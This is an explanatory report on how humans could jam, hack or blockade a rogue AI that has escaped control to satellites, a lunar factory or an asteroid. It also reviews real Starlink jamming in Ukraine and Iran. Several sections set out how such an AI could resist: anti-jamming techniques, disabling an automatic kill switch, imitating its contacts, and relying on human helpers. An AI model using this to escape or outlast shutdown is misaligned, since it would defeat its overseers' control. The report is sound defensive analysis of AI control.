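# Cyber attack, jamming and supply blockade against a rogue AI's foothold in space

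## What a space foothold is and what it needs from Earth

A space foothold is hardware beyond the atmosphere, with its own power and computing, that a rogue AI controls and could use to survive or grow. A rogue AI is one that acts against its operators' wishes and that they can no longer reliably stop. No AI holds such a foothold today, and few people have written about what humans could do against one. The subject is related to two better-known ones, military interference with satellites and the control of AI, where the last step in plans for stopping a runaway system is usually to cut the electricity to a building.

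Instead of blowing up a foothold, humans could use non-destructive measures, which disable a spacecraft or outpost, isolate it or cut off its supplies without breaking it into debris. These include jamming its radio links, attacking its software, damaging its power supply and blockading its cargo. A laser that ruins a satellite's solar panels permanently disables the satellite, but it still counts as non-destructive because the satellite stays in one piece. The distinction matters because debris outlasts the fight. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), a yearly survey of anti-satellite weapons from public sources, counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from the tests of four countries, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

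### Where the worry comes from

The forum post *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, which its author calls a quick draft, argues that an AI could win by leaving Earth. It supposes that several superintelligent AIs exist at once, some attacking and some defending, and that the defenders do what their human controllers intend. Those controllers would be companies, police forces, armies or governments, which may have no mandate or wish to settle space. An attacking AI that escaped there might use the unclaimed resources to build a laser with a beam wider than the Earth, or steer a rock at the planet large enough to cause extinction. Defenders who had stayed on Earth could neither stop the attack nor recover from it. The post generalises this into a "minimum viable defense theorem", under which, if resources can give a decisive advantage,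 the defenders must use enough of them to beat any weapon that someone could build from the rest.

A commenter objected that structures in space are very hard to defend, since tiny pieces of debris destroy satellites and a projectile from Earth might wreck a giant laser for far less than the laser cost to build. The commenter argued that Earth has the advantage until industry in space commands much more energy than Earth does. A reply largely agreed, but added that the same argument would apply to an AI further out that had gathered enough resources.

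Both sides therefore accept that an early foothold is weak, but they don't settle how long it stays weak. The post assumes that the escaped AI can turn raw asteroids and sunlight into weapons, without estimating how many years this would take. A foothold's exposure window is the period in which cutting it off from Earth would still stop its growth or end its operation. If this window is long, the post's conclusion is much weaker.

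Leicht (2026), a writer on AI policy, raises a related worry about companies' plans to put AI chips in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant and there are no neighbours to object. American law would still cover satellites that American firms launch, but a government could no longer send anyone to switch them off. If an AI on such satellites stopped responding, Leicht sees two options left: shooting down one's own industry's satellites or hoping that the company still obeys the courts. Jamming, intrusion and blockade lie between these two. He wants a remote kill switch installed before launch, ideally one that triggers automatically when contact ends. He doubts that ground stations give lasting leverage, since an owner with a backup site could carry on, and expects more from control of the few launch sites.

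### What is in orbit and what is only planned

An orbital data centre is a satellite, or a group of them, that carries AI chips and runs models in orbit. Those flown so far are small. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a feasibility study from May, lists Starcloud-1, a 60 kg test satellite that a startup launched in 2025 with one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. It also lists twelve working satellites in China's Three-Body Computing Constellation, which has run Alibaba's language model Qwen3. In September, Uko (2026), in *China puts AI compute into orbit with Supercomputing-1 satellite*, described another Chinese satellite that processes Earth-observation data on board, but judged that it falls far short of an orbital data centre.

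Google's Project Suncatcher prototype satellite launched on 1 October 2026 (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). Four weeks later, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) reported the first AI answer from a data-centre-class TPU, Google's AI chip, in space. The team sent up a prompt while the satellite passed a ground station, and received a haiku back over Svalbard. According to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026), which takes its hardware details from the news site TechCrunch, the satellite has four TPUs and at most 1 kW of electricity, and runs one chip at a time for about 20 minutes. That is too little computing power for any AI to plan an escape.

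Planned systems are far larger. SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 to launch up to one million data-centre satellites, according to a public notice by the US Federal Communications Commission, FCC (2026). The commission approved the application on 25 November over petitions from Amazon's Kuiper Systems, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) lists collisions and failed disposal among the objections. Each satellite would be 70 to 75 m in size and orbit at an altitude of 500 to 1,002 km, according to Szondy (2026), *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. SpaceX calls the system Starmind, and the first launch is due in 2027, according to Wall (2026), *The heart of Starmind*. The computer inside the satellites, Kyber Galaxy, has 72 of Nvidia's newest GPUs (the processors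 that run AI models) and weighs about half a tonne, according to Mediasat's *Nvidia unveils supercomputer for orbital data centers* (2026).

Forecasts of how quickly AI data centres will be built in orbit vary widely. Mediasat quotes an analyst, Jeff Pu, who thinks SpaceX could have 5 GW of them there by 2028. Leicht estimates that each gigawatt would take 250 launches of Starship, SpaceX's new heavy rocket, so Pu's figure would take about 1,250. Wall puts SpaceX's record for a single year at 165 launches, all with the smaller Falcon 9. Forethought's more cautious forecast seems more likely to be right. It is that orbital data centres will hold no meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, unless AI itself transforms the economy first.

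A foothold, however, needs far less than a meaningful share. If each Starship carries a few dozen satellites, as Leicht assumes, about ten launches would put 300 in orbit. A constellation big enough to worry about could therefore exist years before orbital computing matters commercially.

### Five things a foothold may draw from Earth

Earth can supply a foothold with commands, data, software, spare parts and new equipment. How much these matter depends on where the AI runs. If it runs in a data centre on the ground and steers satellites from there, it depends entirely on the command link, the radio or laser channel that carries instructions to a spacecraft. It loses its foothold if that link is cut. An AI that runs on the foothold's own chips is a harder problem.

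Such an AI could operate without commands from controllers, since it would do their work itself. Satellites already handle much of their own steering. Forethought reports that SpaceX's fleet autonomously makes over 300,000 collision-avoidance manoeuvres a year.

Losing data from Earth would do more harm. A satellite needs to know where debris is to avoid it, and much of that tracking data comes from radars and telescopes on the ground. The AI would also stop receiving news of what humans were planning. If the downlink (transmission from the spacecraft to Earth) failed too, the AI could no longer persuade, pay or hack anyone on Earth. It would still be running, though, which may be enough if the foothold's aim is to last.

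An on-board AI could write its own software patches and keep spare copies of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It might also improve the programs around its model, but an AI on scattered satellites might still depend on Earth for a much better model. Training one requires thousands of chips to exchange data at every step. Forethought puts today's commercial laser links between satellites at 1 to 100 gigabits per second, orders of magnitude too slow for this, and expects early orbital data centres to be limited to running models that have already been trained.

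A technician can replace a chip that fails in a data centre on Earth, but a chip that fails in orbit stays broken, however capable the AI on board is. A foothold that cannot make or receive replacements therefore lasts only as long as its chips and solar panels.

A foothold needs new equipment only to grow. It could last for years without any, but it could not become the industrial power that the forum post describes. Whether it could build its own equipment depends on closure, the share of an off-Earth industry's equipment, by mass, that the industry can make locally.

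Jamming thus cuts off supplies that an on-board AI could mostly replace, while a blockade slowly deprives it of those it could not. Hacking requires an open link, so an AI could shut out hackers by no longer listening to Earth, but it would also give up the data and better models that Earth could send.

### Three assumed cases

How long Earth keeps its leverage over a foothold depends on the kind of foothold. The rest of this report uses three hypothetical cases that cover the range.

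Case A is a few hundred AI satellites at 550 km, in low Earth orbit (the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground). Each circles the planet in about 96 minutes. If each carried one rack the size of Kyber Galaxy, 300 satellites would have 21,600 GPUs, more than the 16,384 older H100s in the Meta cluster from which Forethought takes its failure rates. The satellites cannot manufacture anything. This is the only one of the three cases for which companies have hardware, a licence and a launch date.

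Case B is a 100-tonne robotic factory at the lunar south pole that makes heavy, simple parts from local material and imports its chips. Nothing like it is under construction. NASA plans to land astronauts on the Moon again with Artemis IV in early 2028, and China aims to do so by 2030 and plans a research station near the south pole, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says China Tested Space Weapon in Low-Earth Orbit*. A rack of 72 top-end GPUs for the Moon would add half a percent to the factory's mass if it weighed as much as Kyber Galaxy, so a single small cargo that got past a blockade could matter.

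Case C is a seed factory on an asteroid, a small plant designed to build more plants, which lands once with a stock of parts. It receives no later shipments, so there is no cargo to stop, and a radio signal may take many minutes to reach it. It still depends on the parts it brought from Earth. If it uses its last stored chip before it can make new ones, its computing stops growing. Case C is entirely conjecture, and it is the closest of the cases to the scenario in the forum post.

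### The weapons that already exist

Governments have been building tools to use against one another's satellites for decades. The Secure World Foundation sorts these tools into five categories, only some of which create debris.

| Kind | How it works | Debris |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-ascent | A missile climbs from the ground and hits the satellite | Yes |
| Co-orbital | A spacecraft manoeuvres close to the target, then rams, shoots, grabs or disturbs it | Depends on the method |
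| Electronic warfare | A transmitter drowns the wanted signal (jamming) or imitates it (spoofing) | No |
| Directed energy | A laser or microwave beam dazzles sensors or damages parts | Usually none |
| Cyber | An intruder attacks the software of the spacecraft or of its ground segment, the antennas, control centres, networks and user terminals on Earth | Usually none |

The co-orbital row needs the most care because these weapons can be destructive or non-destructive. A projectile fired in orbit can shatter its target, but Chinese spacecraft have also latched onto other Chinese satellites and moved them to new orbits, which would be non-destructive if done to a foothold. Thirteen countries have such weapons or are working on them, and Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) says the United States, Russia and China have the most significant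 arsenals.

The Secure World Foundation found that only non-destructive counterspace capabilities are being used in active military conflicts. *The Counterspace Surge*, by the survey's editors (Samson and Brett, 2026), mentions 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the war between Russia and Ukraine from February 2022 to March 2025. It also describes how Iran, during protests in January 2026, spoofed terminals of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and briefly pushed its own population offline. Iran's interference reached receivers on the ground but left the satellites unharmed, and it worked because people wanted the service. A rogue AI running on the satellites would have no subscribers to lose, so this precedent counts for less against Case A than it first seems to.

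The foundation's information stops at 28 February 2026, and more has become public about weapons in orbit since then. On 14 September the US Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, acknowledged for the first time that the United States has them. Mint's *Is the orbit next battlefield?* cites experts, interviewed by Al Jazeera, who think they are most likely jammers. The Reuters story *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026) reports that in late October China tested what one source called part of a kinetic system, which can strike another satellite with a missile or projectile. Two of the story's four anonymous sources said the test left no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*, say it is unclear exactly what China tested and note that a country can fire a projectile in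 orbit without hitting anything.

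## How jamming a space link works and where it stops working

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with a stronger one and does no damage to the spacecraft. *Satellite Jamming*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it entirely reversible because communication resumes as soon as the jammer is switched off. Humans could jam a foothold's uplink (transmission from Earth to the spacecraft), its downlink (transmission back to Earth) or both, but jamming each one takes different equipment in a different place.

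### Jamming the uplink and the downlink

To jam an uplink, the jammer's operators find out which frequency the satellite receives on, point an antenna at the satellite and transmit noise on that frequency. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre that serves the US government, says in its catalogue of attacks on spacecraft that the jammer must be in the area on Earth from which the satellite's antenna picks up signals. It must also match the wanted signal's polarisation (the direction in which the radio wave vibrates) and allow for the Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by the satellite's motion. The noise must be strong enough to cause so many errors that the satellite's receiver can't decode its commands.

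A single uplink jammer disrupts the link for everyone who uses it, even if it is far from all of them. *The Physics of Space Security*, a 2005 reference manual, describes how Iranians in Cuba reportedly jammed American broadcasts to Iran in July 2003 by overpowering the uplink to the satellite Telstar 12. They stopped after talks between the parties. Telstar 12 was an easy target because commercial broadcasting satellites accept signals from a wide area and, according to the manual, often repeat them with minimal processing. A satellite full of AI chips could filter its incoming signals much more thoroughly.

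Downlink jamming needs less power, because the satellite's signal is weak by the time it reaches the ground and a nearby jammer only has to match it, but the effect is local. Many ground terminals have directional antennas that point at the sky, so the jammer typically has to be above the terminal, on an aircraft or a satellite (MITRE, *Downlink Jamming*). The jammer's operators also have to know roughly where the terminal is. If the AI has human helpers on Earth who only listen, their equipment gives off almost no signal that could reveal where it is.

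Chinese engineers simulated a grid of jammers against Starlink, using its real orbital data, to estimate how many it would take to cover a whole territory (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Simulation research of distributed jamming against mega-constellation downlink communication transmissions*). They found that a jammer transmitting at 26 dBW, about 400 W, covers 38.5 km² on average. According to a summary by the Royal Australian Air Force, covering Taiwan would take about 935 to 2,000 airborne jammers. The number is high partly because a jammed connection switches to another satellite within seconds, according to The Independent. At 38.5 km² per jammer, covering all the land on Earth would take nearly four million. Downlink jamming is therefore only practical against contacts whose rough location is known.

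### The jamming-to-signal ratio

How well jamming works depends mainly on the jamming-to-signal ratio, which is the unwanted power divided by the wanted power at the receiver. It follows from a textbook formula for radio links, which appears in a lecture from KFUPM, a Saudi university:

received power = P × G × g × (λ / 4πR)²

P is the transmitter's power and G is the gain of its antenna, meaning how strongly the antenna concentrates that power towards the receiver. The receiving antenna's gain, g, depends on the direction the signal comes from. λ is the wavelength and R is the distance. Dividing the formula for the jammer (j) by the formula for the wanted signal (s) gives the ratio. The wavelengths cancel because both use the same frequency.

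J/S = (Pj × Gj) / (Ps × Gs) × (Rs / Rj)² × (gj / gs)

Engineers usually state the ratio in decibels, which lets them subtract instead of divide. A ratio of 10 dB means ten times, 20 dB a hundred times and 30 dB a thousand times. In an example from JED, an electronic-warfare journal, a jamming signal arrives at −100 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt) and the wanted signal at −110 dBm. The ratio is 10 dB, so the jamming is ten times stronger.

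If the AI's contact is also on Earth, the Moon's distance does not make a receiver there much harder to jam than one in low Earth orbit. A signal from the ground arrives at the Moon about 490,000 times (57 dB) weaker than at a satellite 550 km overhead, but the jammer's signal and the contact's signal weaken by the same factor, so the distance term in the formula is almost exactly 1. *The Physics of Space Security* uses this argument to explain why ground stations can jam geosynchronous satellites, 36,000 km up.

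The cancellation is more exact for the Moon than for low orbit. When a satellite at 550 km altitude is 10 degrees above a jammer's horizon, the jammer is 3.3 times as far from it as a transmitter directly underneath, so the jammer's signal arrives about 10 dB weaker for the same radiated power. The distances from any two points on Earth to the Moon differ by less than 2%, or about 0.15 dB.

According to CSIS's *Space System Threats* (2018), a chapter from an American military primer, an uplink jammer on the ground must be roughly as powerful as the ground transmitter it opposes. That can take a lot of power, because stations that talk to distant spacecraft have large dishes. If the AI's helpers had a 34 m dish, a jammer with a 3 m dish would need about 130 times their transmitter power to match their signal.

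### Where the jammers would have to stand

A jammer can only reach a satellite that is above its horizon. The share of the Earth's surface from which a satellite is visible is (1 − r / (r + h)) / 2, where r is the Earth's radius and h is the satellite's altitude. At 550 km, it is 4%. Ground stations generally need a satellite to be at least 5 to 10 degrees above the horizon, because buildings and thick air interfere with signals at lower angles. With a 10-degree limit, the share falls to 1.7%, a circle about 1,670 km in radius.

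Covering the whole planet with such circles would take at least 59 jamming sites, and realistically more, since the circles have to overlap. Many of the sites would have to be on ships. A satellite at 550 km moves so fast that it stays within a site's circle for at most about eight minutes before the next site has to take over.

Each site needs enough beams for all the satellites above it. If the 300 satellites of Case A were spread evenly around the Earth, about five would be within reach of each site at a time, but they might be bunched together. Data-centre satellites would probably fly in a dawn-dusk orbit, which roughly follows the line between day and night, because a solar panel there yields three to five times as much energy as at a good site on the ground, by Forethought's estimate. If all 300 were evenly spaced along one such ring, a site near the equator would have up to 25 in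 reach at once for about two hours around dawn and two around dusk, and none for the rest of the day. Sites near the poles would always have some in reach.

Jammers in orbit could get much closer than ground stations. *The Physics of Space Security* estimates that a jammer near its target would need tens of thousands of times less power than a ground station to produce an equal signal. But it would have trouble staying in position. The satellite's antenna for ground links points down, so the jammer has to fly lower, where orbital speeds are higher, and it overtakes its target. Even 1 km below, it would leave the antenna's coverage area within two to three hours. A jammer that trailed the satellite in the same orbit could stay at a constant distance, but it would reach the antenna only through its sidelobes, the directions in which the antenna is weakly sensitive. *The Physics of Space Security*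 puts that sensitivity many factors of ten below the main beam's.

A more recent simulation, *Optimal Satellite Maneuvers for Spaceborne Jamming Attacks* (2025), had more promising results for jamming. Its jammer holds an efficient position only while its target is communicating, and disrupts the uplink without the effort of a constant chase. But the simulation had only one jammer and one target. Case A would need hundreds of jammers, and AI satellites that already steer themselves could move out of the way.

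### The Moon and the asteroids

An outpost on the Moon could reject most jammers by choosing where to point its dish. The Earth spans about 1.9 degrees in the lunar sky, while a 3 m dish working at 26 GHz, in the Ka band, has a beam about 0.27 degrees wide. That beam covers a spot on Earth about 1,800 km across, or about 0.5% of the planet's surface. A jammer outside the spot would have to get in through the dish's sidelobes. If the dish were 30 dB less sensitive in that direction, the jammer would need a thousand times more power than one inside the spot.

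A spot 1,800 km across still covers several countries. If it were centred on a ground station in Paris, jammers in London could work at nearly full strength, and one in Berlin would be at the edge. A government could therefore jam the link to a ground station in a neighbouring country that refused to close it. A 10 m dish would shrink the spot to about 540 km. A dish is heavy and simple, so the factory in Case B might be able to make one from local material.

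An outpost on the far side of the Moon has no direct line to Earth, so it needs a relay satellite in view of both. Humans could jam the relay's uplink from Earth just as they would jam a dish on the near side, and if there is only one relay, this would cut off the outpost. The link between the relay and the outpost would be much harder to jam, because the jammer would have to be near the Moon.

A very distant foothold can't use its dish to separate its contact on Earth from a jammer there. At 150 million km, the Earth's distance from the Sun, the beam of the same 3 m dish would be about 700,000 km wide when it reached Earth, or 55 times the planet's diameter. Every jammer on the side of the Earth facing the asteroid would then be in the main beam along with the AI's contact. Case C is therefore geometrically the easiest of the three to jam, if the jammer can match the power of a deep-space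 ground station, but it is also the case in which the foothold needs a link least.

### How a foothold could resist

An AI that controls both the satellites and their software could use every standard defence against jamming. The most basic is spread spectrum, in which the sender uses a code to spread a slow message over a much wider band than it needs. The receiver uses the same code to compress the message back into a narrow band, while the jamming stays spread out. The advantage equals the bandwidth divided by the data rate, so a 1 kbit/s message spread over 10 MHz gains a factor of 10,000, or 40 dB.

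The receiver needs some of this gain to read the message. If the message must be ten times stronger than the noise, 30 dB remain, so the link works until the jamming at the receiver is a thousand times stronger than the signal. With equal antennas, a jammer would need 100 kW to stop a 100 W transmitter. This much protection is only possible at low data rates. At 1 Mbit/s in the same 10 MHz, the gain is 10 dB, all of which the receiver needs, so the jammer only has to match the transmitter's power.

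Frequency hopping is another way to use a wide band. Sender and receiver jump between frequencies in a secret pattern, and a jammer that doesn't know the pattern has to cover them all. Hopping among 1,000 channels would cut the jammer's power in each channel by a factor of 1,000, again 30 dB. The jammer could try to follow the hops, but it has to detect each one before sending noise to the satellite. If the path from sender to jammer to satellite is 100 km longer than the direct path, the noise arrives a third of a millisecond late, and by then a link that hops several thousand times a second has changed frequency. For this reason, the specialist blog Satellite Observation (2024) describes hopping as an advantage for the defence on military satellites.

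Both methods reduce the link's capacity, as the 2005 manual points out. Karl Fuchs, whose company sells anti-jamming equipment, told RF Globalnet (2022) that spread spectrum needs extra bandwidth and works best in combination with a filter that removes the jamming signal. Both methods also depend on a shared secret code. If humans had the code, for instance from seizing the AI's ground equipment, a well-timed jammer could use it to cancel the gain. The AI would then have to get a new code to its remaining contacts.

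Nulling separates signals by direction instead of frequency. An antenna made of many small elements can combine their signals so that it picks up almost nothing from the jammer's direction but stays sensitive towards the wanted transmitter. Jia, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Uplink Anti-Jamming in LEO Mega-Constellations via Game-Theoretic Beamforming*, simulated a satellite at 550 km and four jammers in a ring around a user on the ground. When the ring was wide, the satellite cancelled the jammers with little loss. When the jammers were within about 5 km of the user, the link became effectively unusable, because the user and a jammer were only half a degree apart as seen from orbit.

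Humans who can bring a jammer within 5 km of the AI's contact can often send the police instead. Close-range jamming would be useful mainly where they know the area but not the building, or cannot legally enter.

Several satellites that share their signals resist jamming better than one, because the jammer and the user are at different angles from each satellite. Jia and colleagues simulated a jammer 1 km from the user, using the orbits of real Starlink satellites. Their parameter table gives the jammer a hundred times the user's power, although their text says ten times. With one satellite, the capacity was close to zero. With three, it exceeded 7.5 bits per second per hertz in more than half of the simulated moments, which is 750 Mbit/s over their 100 MHz channel. With five, the capacity was higher still.

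The jammer in that test was a dish pointed only at the nearest satellite. Jia and colleagues also tried a jammer that could aim at several satellites at once and had information about how the user was transmitting. It tended to copy the user's beam directions when one or three satellites were available, and capacity rose substantially only with five. These results probably overstate how well the defence works, because the simulation assumes that the user can work out the jammer's signal paths and that the satellites can correct for their different delays and clocks. However, an AI that ran the whole constellation would be well placed to solve such problems.

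Links between satellites also let one working connection serve the whole group. If one of the 300 satellites in Case A received data over an unwatched stretch of ocean, it could pass the data to the other 299. Radio jammers have no effect on laser links, but radio links between satellites are more exposed. In the simulations in *Jamming Analysis between Non-Cooperative Mega-Constellations Based on Satellite Network Capacity*, a rival constellation's jamming power, size and orbital inclination all significantly affected how much data a network could carry.

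The AI could also use lasers to reach the ground. Jamming such a link would take another laser inside the receiving telescope's narrow field of view. For an uplink, a telescope on a satellite 550 km up with a field of view of a hundredth of a degree would see a circle about 100 m across, so the jammer would have to be within about 100 m of the AI's ground transmitter. Weather is a bigger obstacle than jamming, since clouds and rain weaken the beam. An AI that relied on lasers would want receivers in several places with different weather, but each extra receiver is one more that humans could find.

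### What a surviving link could carry

Jamming that can't cut a link completely can still slow it enough to limit what the AI can send and receive. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is one terabyte. Sending it takes 22 hours at 100 Mbit/s, but about 250 years at the 1 kbit/s that survived in the spread-spectrum example. An AI whose foothold had only the slow link could not receive a new large model from Earth or send a copy of itself back in any useful time.

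A link jammed down to 1 kbit/s could still carry 10.8 MB a day, or more than 5,000 pages of plain text, which is plenty for news, instructions and messages to helpers. A list of 30,000 pieces of debris, with 140 bytes of orbital data for each, would take about nine hours to send, so the AI could still receive collision warnings. A 100 MB file that adjusted its existing model would take nine days, and a small model of 10 GB would take two and a half years. Jamming at this level would stop the AI from getting a much better model, but not from taking or giving orders.

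Gaps in the jamming matter more than the slow link does. A terabyte takes 22 hours to transfer at full speed, or 0.25% of a year, and the AI can send or receive the file in pieces. If a campaign blocked the fast link 99.7% of the time over a year, the remaining 26 hours would be enough for the whole model. Even that much blocking would be hard to achieve against 300 linked satellites, any of which might get through.

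### Isolation is not shutdown

Losing the link disables a foothold only if the AI controlling it runs on the ground, and even then the AI itself keeps running. Many ordinary satellites can operate without commands for some time, as *The Physics of Space Security* points out, so an attacker who jams a command link may not know right away whether the attack has worked. If a capable AI is on board, jamming might make no visible difference at all.

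Jamming the uplink also blocks any shutdown command that humans send. A satellite with the kind of kill switch that Leicht proposes wouldn't need a command, because the switch triggers automatically when contact ends. Jamming would then switch the satellite off, unless the AI had already disabled the switch or learned to imitate the contact. If the satellite has no such switch, the jammers would have to keep running for as long as the foothold lasted, because the link returns as soon as they stop.

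Even then, jamming would not shorten the life of a foothold that already has its model, its software and its spare parts on board.

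## What jamming has done to satellite services since 2022

Starlink is the closest existing equivalent to the satellites in Case A. It has thousands of satellites in low orbit, and SpaceX can change how their radios operate by sending new software. Russia and Iran have both tried to jam it, and the results are the best public evidence of how well a large constellation works when a state attacks its radio links.

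### Starlink in Ukraine

Russian forces have tried to jam Starlink for most of the war that began in February 2022. Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* (2026) is an account by a Ukrainian specialist who wrote a manual for soldiers using Starlink in 2022 and worked with SpaceX's engineers against the jamming. The specialist says that network adjustments and terminal software updates helped, both early on and later. Software controls most of how the satellites and terminals transmit, so SpaceX could respond to a jammer without replacing equipment. The account contains no measurements, so it can't show how much service the early updates restored.

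Russia later built jammers specifically for Starlink. According to the specialist, it developed several in 2023 and deployed an expensive one in spring 2024. That jammer had little effect even where it worked best, and it had to be placed close to the front, where it did not last long.

Ukrainian officers reported Starlink outages from May 2024 and blamed Russian tests of new electronic-warfare methods, according to *Russia and China are threatening SpaceX's Starlink satellite constellation, new report finds*. The article, which covers an earlier Secure World Foundation report, also mentions leaked American military documents that suggest Russia used at least three installations of a system called Tobol against Starlink over Eastern Europe. Tobol was originally meant to protect Russian satellites from jamming. By April 2025 the foundation considered Russia increasingly successful at blocking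 Ukraine's use of Starlink, according to Breaking Defense's *Counterspace capabilities advancing around the globe* (2025). The foundation cited press reports about a newer Russian system, Kalinka, which is supposed to detect and disrupt Starlink signals.

The specialist, by contrast, denies that anyone has ever noticeably suppressed a network in low orbit. That claim is too strong if the officers' reports are right. The specialist also helped to defend the service, and so has a reason to rate it highly. But the foundation relied on leaks and press reports, and neither side has published loss rates over time. The evidence supports outages in particular places but does not show that Russia ever kept Starlink off the whole front.

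### Starlink in Iran

On 8 January 2026, during mass protests, Iran cut off its national internet, which left Starlink as one of the few ways to reach the outside world. *You Can't Block Space Internet* (Uren, 2026) reports that activists estimated the country had about 50,000 terminals, all of them illegal.

The clearest evidence concerns spoofing, or fake signals. A Starlink terminal normally uses GPS to find its position, which it needs in order to point a narrow beam at a fast-moving satellite. Blocking GPS is much easier than blocking the internet signal itself, according to Firstpost. *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) describes technology expert Nariman Gharib's analysis of debug data from one terminal in Iran. The terminal was receiving signals from 18 GPS satellites, but its software had rejected them as untrustworthy. Gharib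 concluded that someone was sending fake signals, because plain jamming would have left the terminal with few satellites or none.

With GPS switched off, the terminal fell back on less accurate methods and pointed its beam 1 to 1.2 degrees off target. It still joined the network, but it lost 20 to 22% of its data packets over five minutes, compared with less than 1% on a normal connection, and it never had a stable connection in 24 minutes.

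Iran probably also jammed Starlink's own frequencies, though the evidence is less direct. The monitoring group Filterwatch collected reports from network specialists, who thought the jammers were portable or mounted on vehicles (Filterwatch's *Starlink’s Resilience Despite Interference While Iran Moves Toward a Sustainable Isolation* (2026)). The interference affected some neighbourhoods but not others and changed from hour to hour, as it would if the transmitters were moving. Alp Toker, director of the internet monitor NetBlocks, thought the tactics closely resembled Russia's in Ukraine (Desmarais's *Iran could be blocking Starlink during internet blackout* (2026)).

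Estimates of the damage vary widely. CircleID's *Why Starlink is Failing to Pierce Iran’s Total Internet Blackout* (2026) quotes Amir Rashidi, director of digital rights at the Miaan Group, who gave the highest early estimate. NasNet, an activist group that promotes Starlink in Iran, gave figures from before and after it worked with Starlink's engineers.

| Source | Packet loss | Where and when | Basis |
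|---|---|---|---|
| Amir Rashidi | About 30%, rising above 80% by about 10 p.m. | Some areas, 8 to 10 January | Anonymous reports from users |
| NasNet | About 35%, falling to about 10% | Tehran, before and after SpaceX adapted | A social media post |
| Filterwatch | 10 to 40% | Some neighbourhoods, mainly in Tehran, from the night of 11 January | Its own research and field reports |
| Nariman Gharib | 20 to 22% | One terminal, January | Data from the terminal itself |

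The figures differ largely because they describe different places and times. Rashidi said that losses reached 80% "in some areas", and Militarnyi traces how news outlets turned this into a figure for the whole country. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled crown prince, also gave a figure of 80%, but his was the share of his contacts using Starlink who had lost access at the same time.

Only Gharib's figure comes from published terminal data. The data show how the interference worked, but one terminal out of 50,000 can't show how far it spread. The four estimates are consistent if affected parts of Tehran typically lost 10 to 40% of packets, and far more during some hours in the places where protests were strongest.

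SpaceX's response helped, but the jamming continued. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation said at a panel in May that a fix for the spoofing came out "pretty quickly" (CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026)). Militarnyi's specialist thinks the fix let terminals find their position from Starlink's own signals instead of GPS. Reports of the improvement appeared on 10 January. Filterwatch recorded intense jamming again the next night, but the service kept working.

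Even during the worst of these losses, a user who kept resending data could still have sent short messages. If each packet has an 80% chance of being lost, independently of the others, it takes five attempts on average to deliver one, and a packet sent 20 times has about a 99% chance of arriving. Video calls and browsing would be unusable at that loss rate.

Later figures from 2026 are no better supported. Iran shut down its internet again from 1 March to 26 May, during the war that followed American and Israeli strikes. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* says Starlink disruption in the region reached up to 80% between 28 February and 30 April, but gives no source. Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, the secretary of Iran's Supreme Council of Cyberspace, later claimed that about 80% of Starlink packets had been disrupted in the winter unrest, according to Tehran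 Times' *Iran develops countermeasures against Starlink*. The Times of Israel's *Iran says it disabled Starlink terminals during protests* notes that he did not name the technology. He also had an obvious interest in discouraging people from buying terminals.

### Interference with satellite navigation

Jamming of satellite navigation has spread much further than jamming of Starlink, because navigation signals are very weak when they reach the ground. The European Commission has criticised Russia for GPS jamming in the Baltic region that affects civil aviation, according to Breaking Defense. The Space Review reports that 1,100 vessels near the Strait of Hormuz lost navigation signals or received false positions between 28 February and 30 April 2026.

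Most of this interference comes from transmitters on or near the ground, but some comes from orbit. Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys (2026), in *Chasing Lightning*, searched seven years of data from 165 reference stations for moments when GPS signal quality dropped at many of them at once. They found 75 days since 2019 with at least one event that cut the signal-to-noise ratio at some station by 5 dB or more. On 9 June 2021, the same burst affected 58 stations, including some in Finland, Italy and Greenland, an area too wide for any transmitter on the ground or on an aircraft to cover.

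To find the source of the interference, Clements and colleagues compared when it reached different receivers and how much signal each station lost, then checked the results against known satellite orbits. The results matched a small group of Russian early-warning satellites, which watch for missile launches from elongated orbits called Molniya orbits. The bursts happened mostly during business hours on weekdays, which suggests that people were triggering them, but the paper leaves open whether they meant to interfere with GPS.

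These satellites show that a single transmitter in a high orbit can degrade reception across a continent, which would avoid the horizon problem that limits jammers on the ground. But each burst lasted less than ten seconds, so even ten bursts on each of the 75 days would total only about two hours in seven years. The bursts also affected receivers that accept signals from most of the sky, whereas a foothold could receive through a narrow beam.

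Navigation jamming could cause some trouble for Case A, since satellites in low orbit often use GPS to find their position. An AI that ran the whole constellation could probably do without GPS by measuring the distances between its own satellites and a few fixed points.

### The jammers that states have

Russia has the best-documented jamming arsenal. It has ground-based systems that can jam the uplinks and downlinks of communications satellites, and it may be developing high-powered jammers for use in orbit, according to the Secure World Foundation's 2026 assessment, as reported by Breaking Defense. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, has condemned Russia and North Korea for jamming satellites in peacetime. China has researched jamming systems extensively and appears to have deployed some, but there is no public evidence that it has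 used them in military operations. The foundation says the United States and Israel also have jamming capabilities.

The most discussed Russian system is Krasukha-4, a mobile jammer. According to an American military description cited by Desmarais, it can jam satellites in low Earth orbit up to 300 km away. If that range is right, it falls well short of Starlink satellites 550 km up, or of those in Case A, even when they pass directly overhead. Iran reportedly has a similar system, Cobra V8, and may have received Russian jammers, but no published evidence links a particular model to the January interference.

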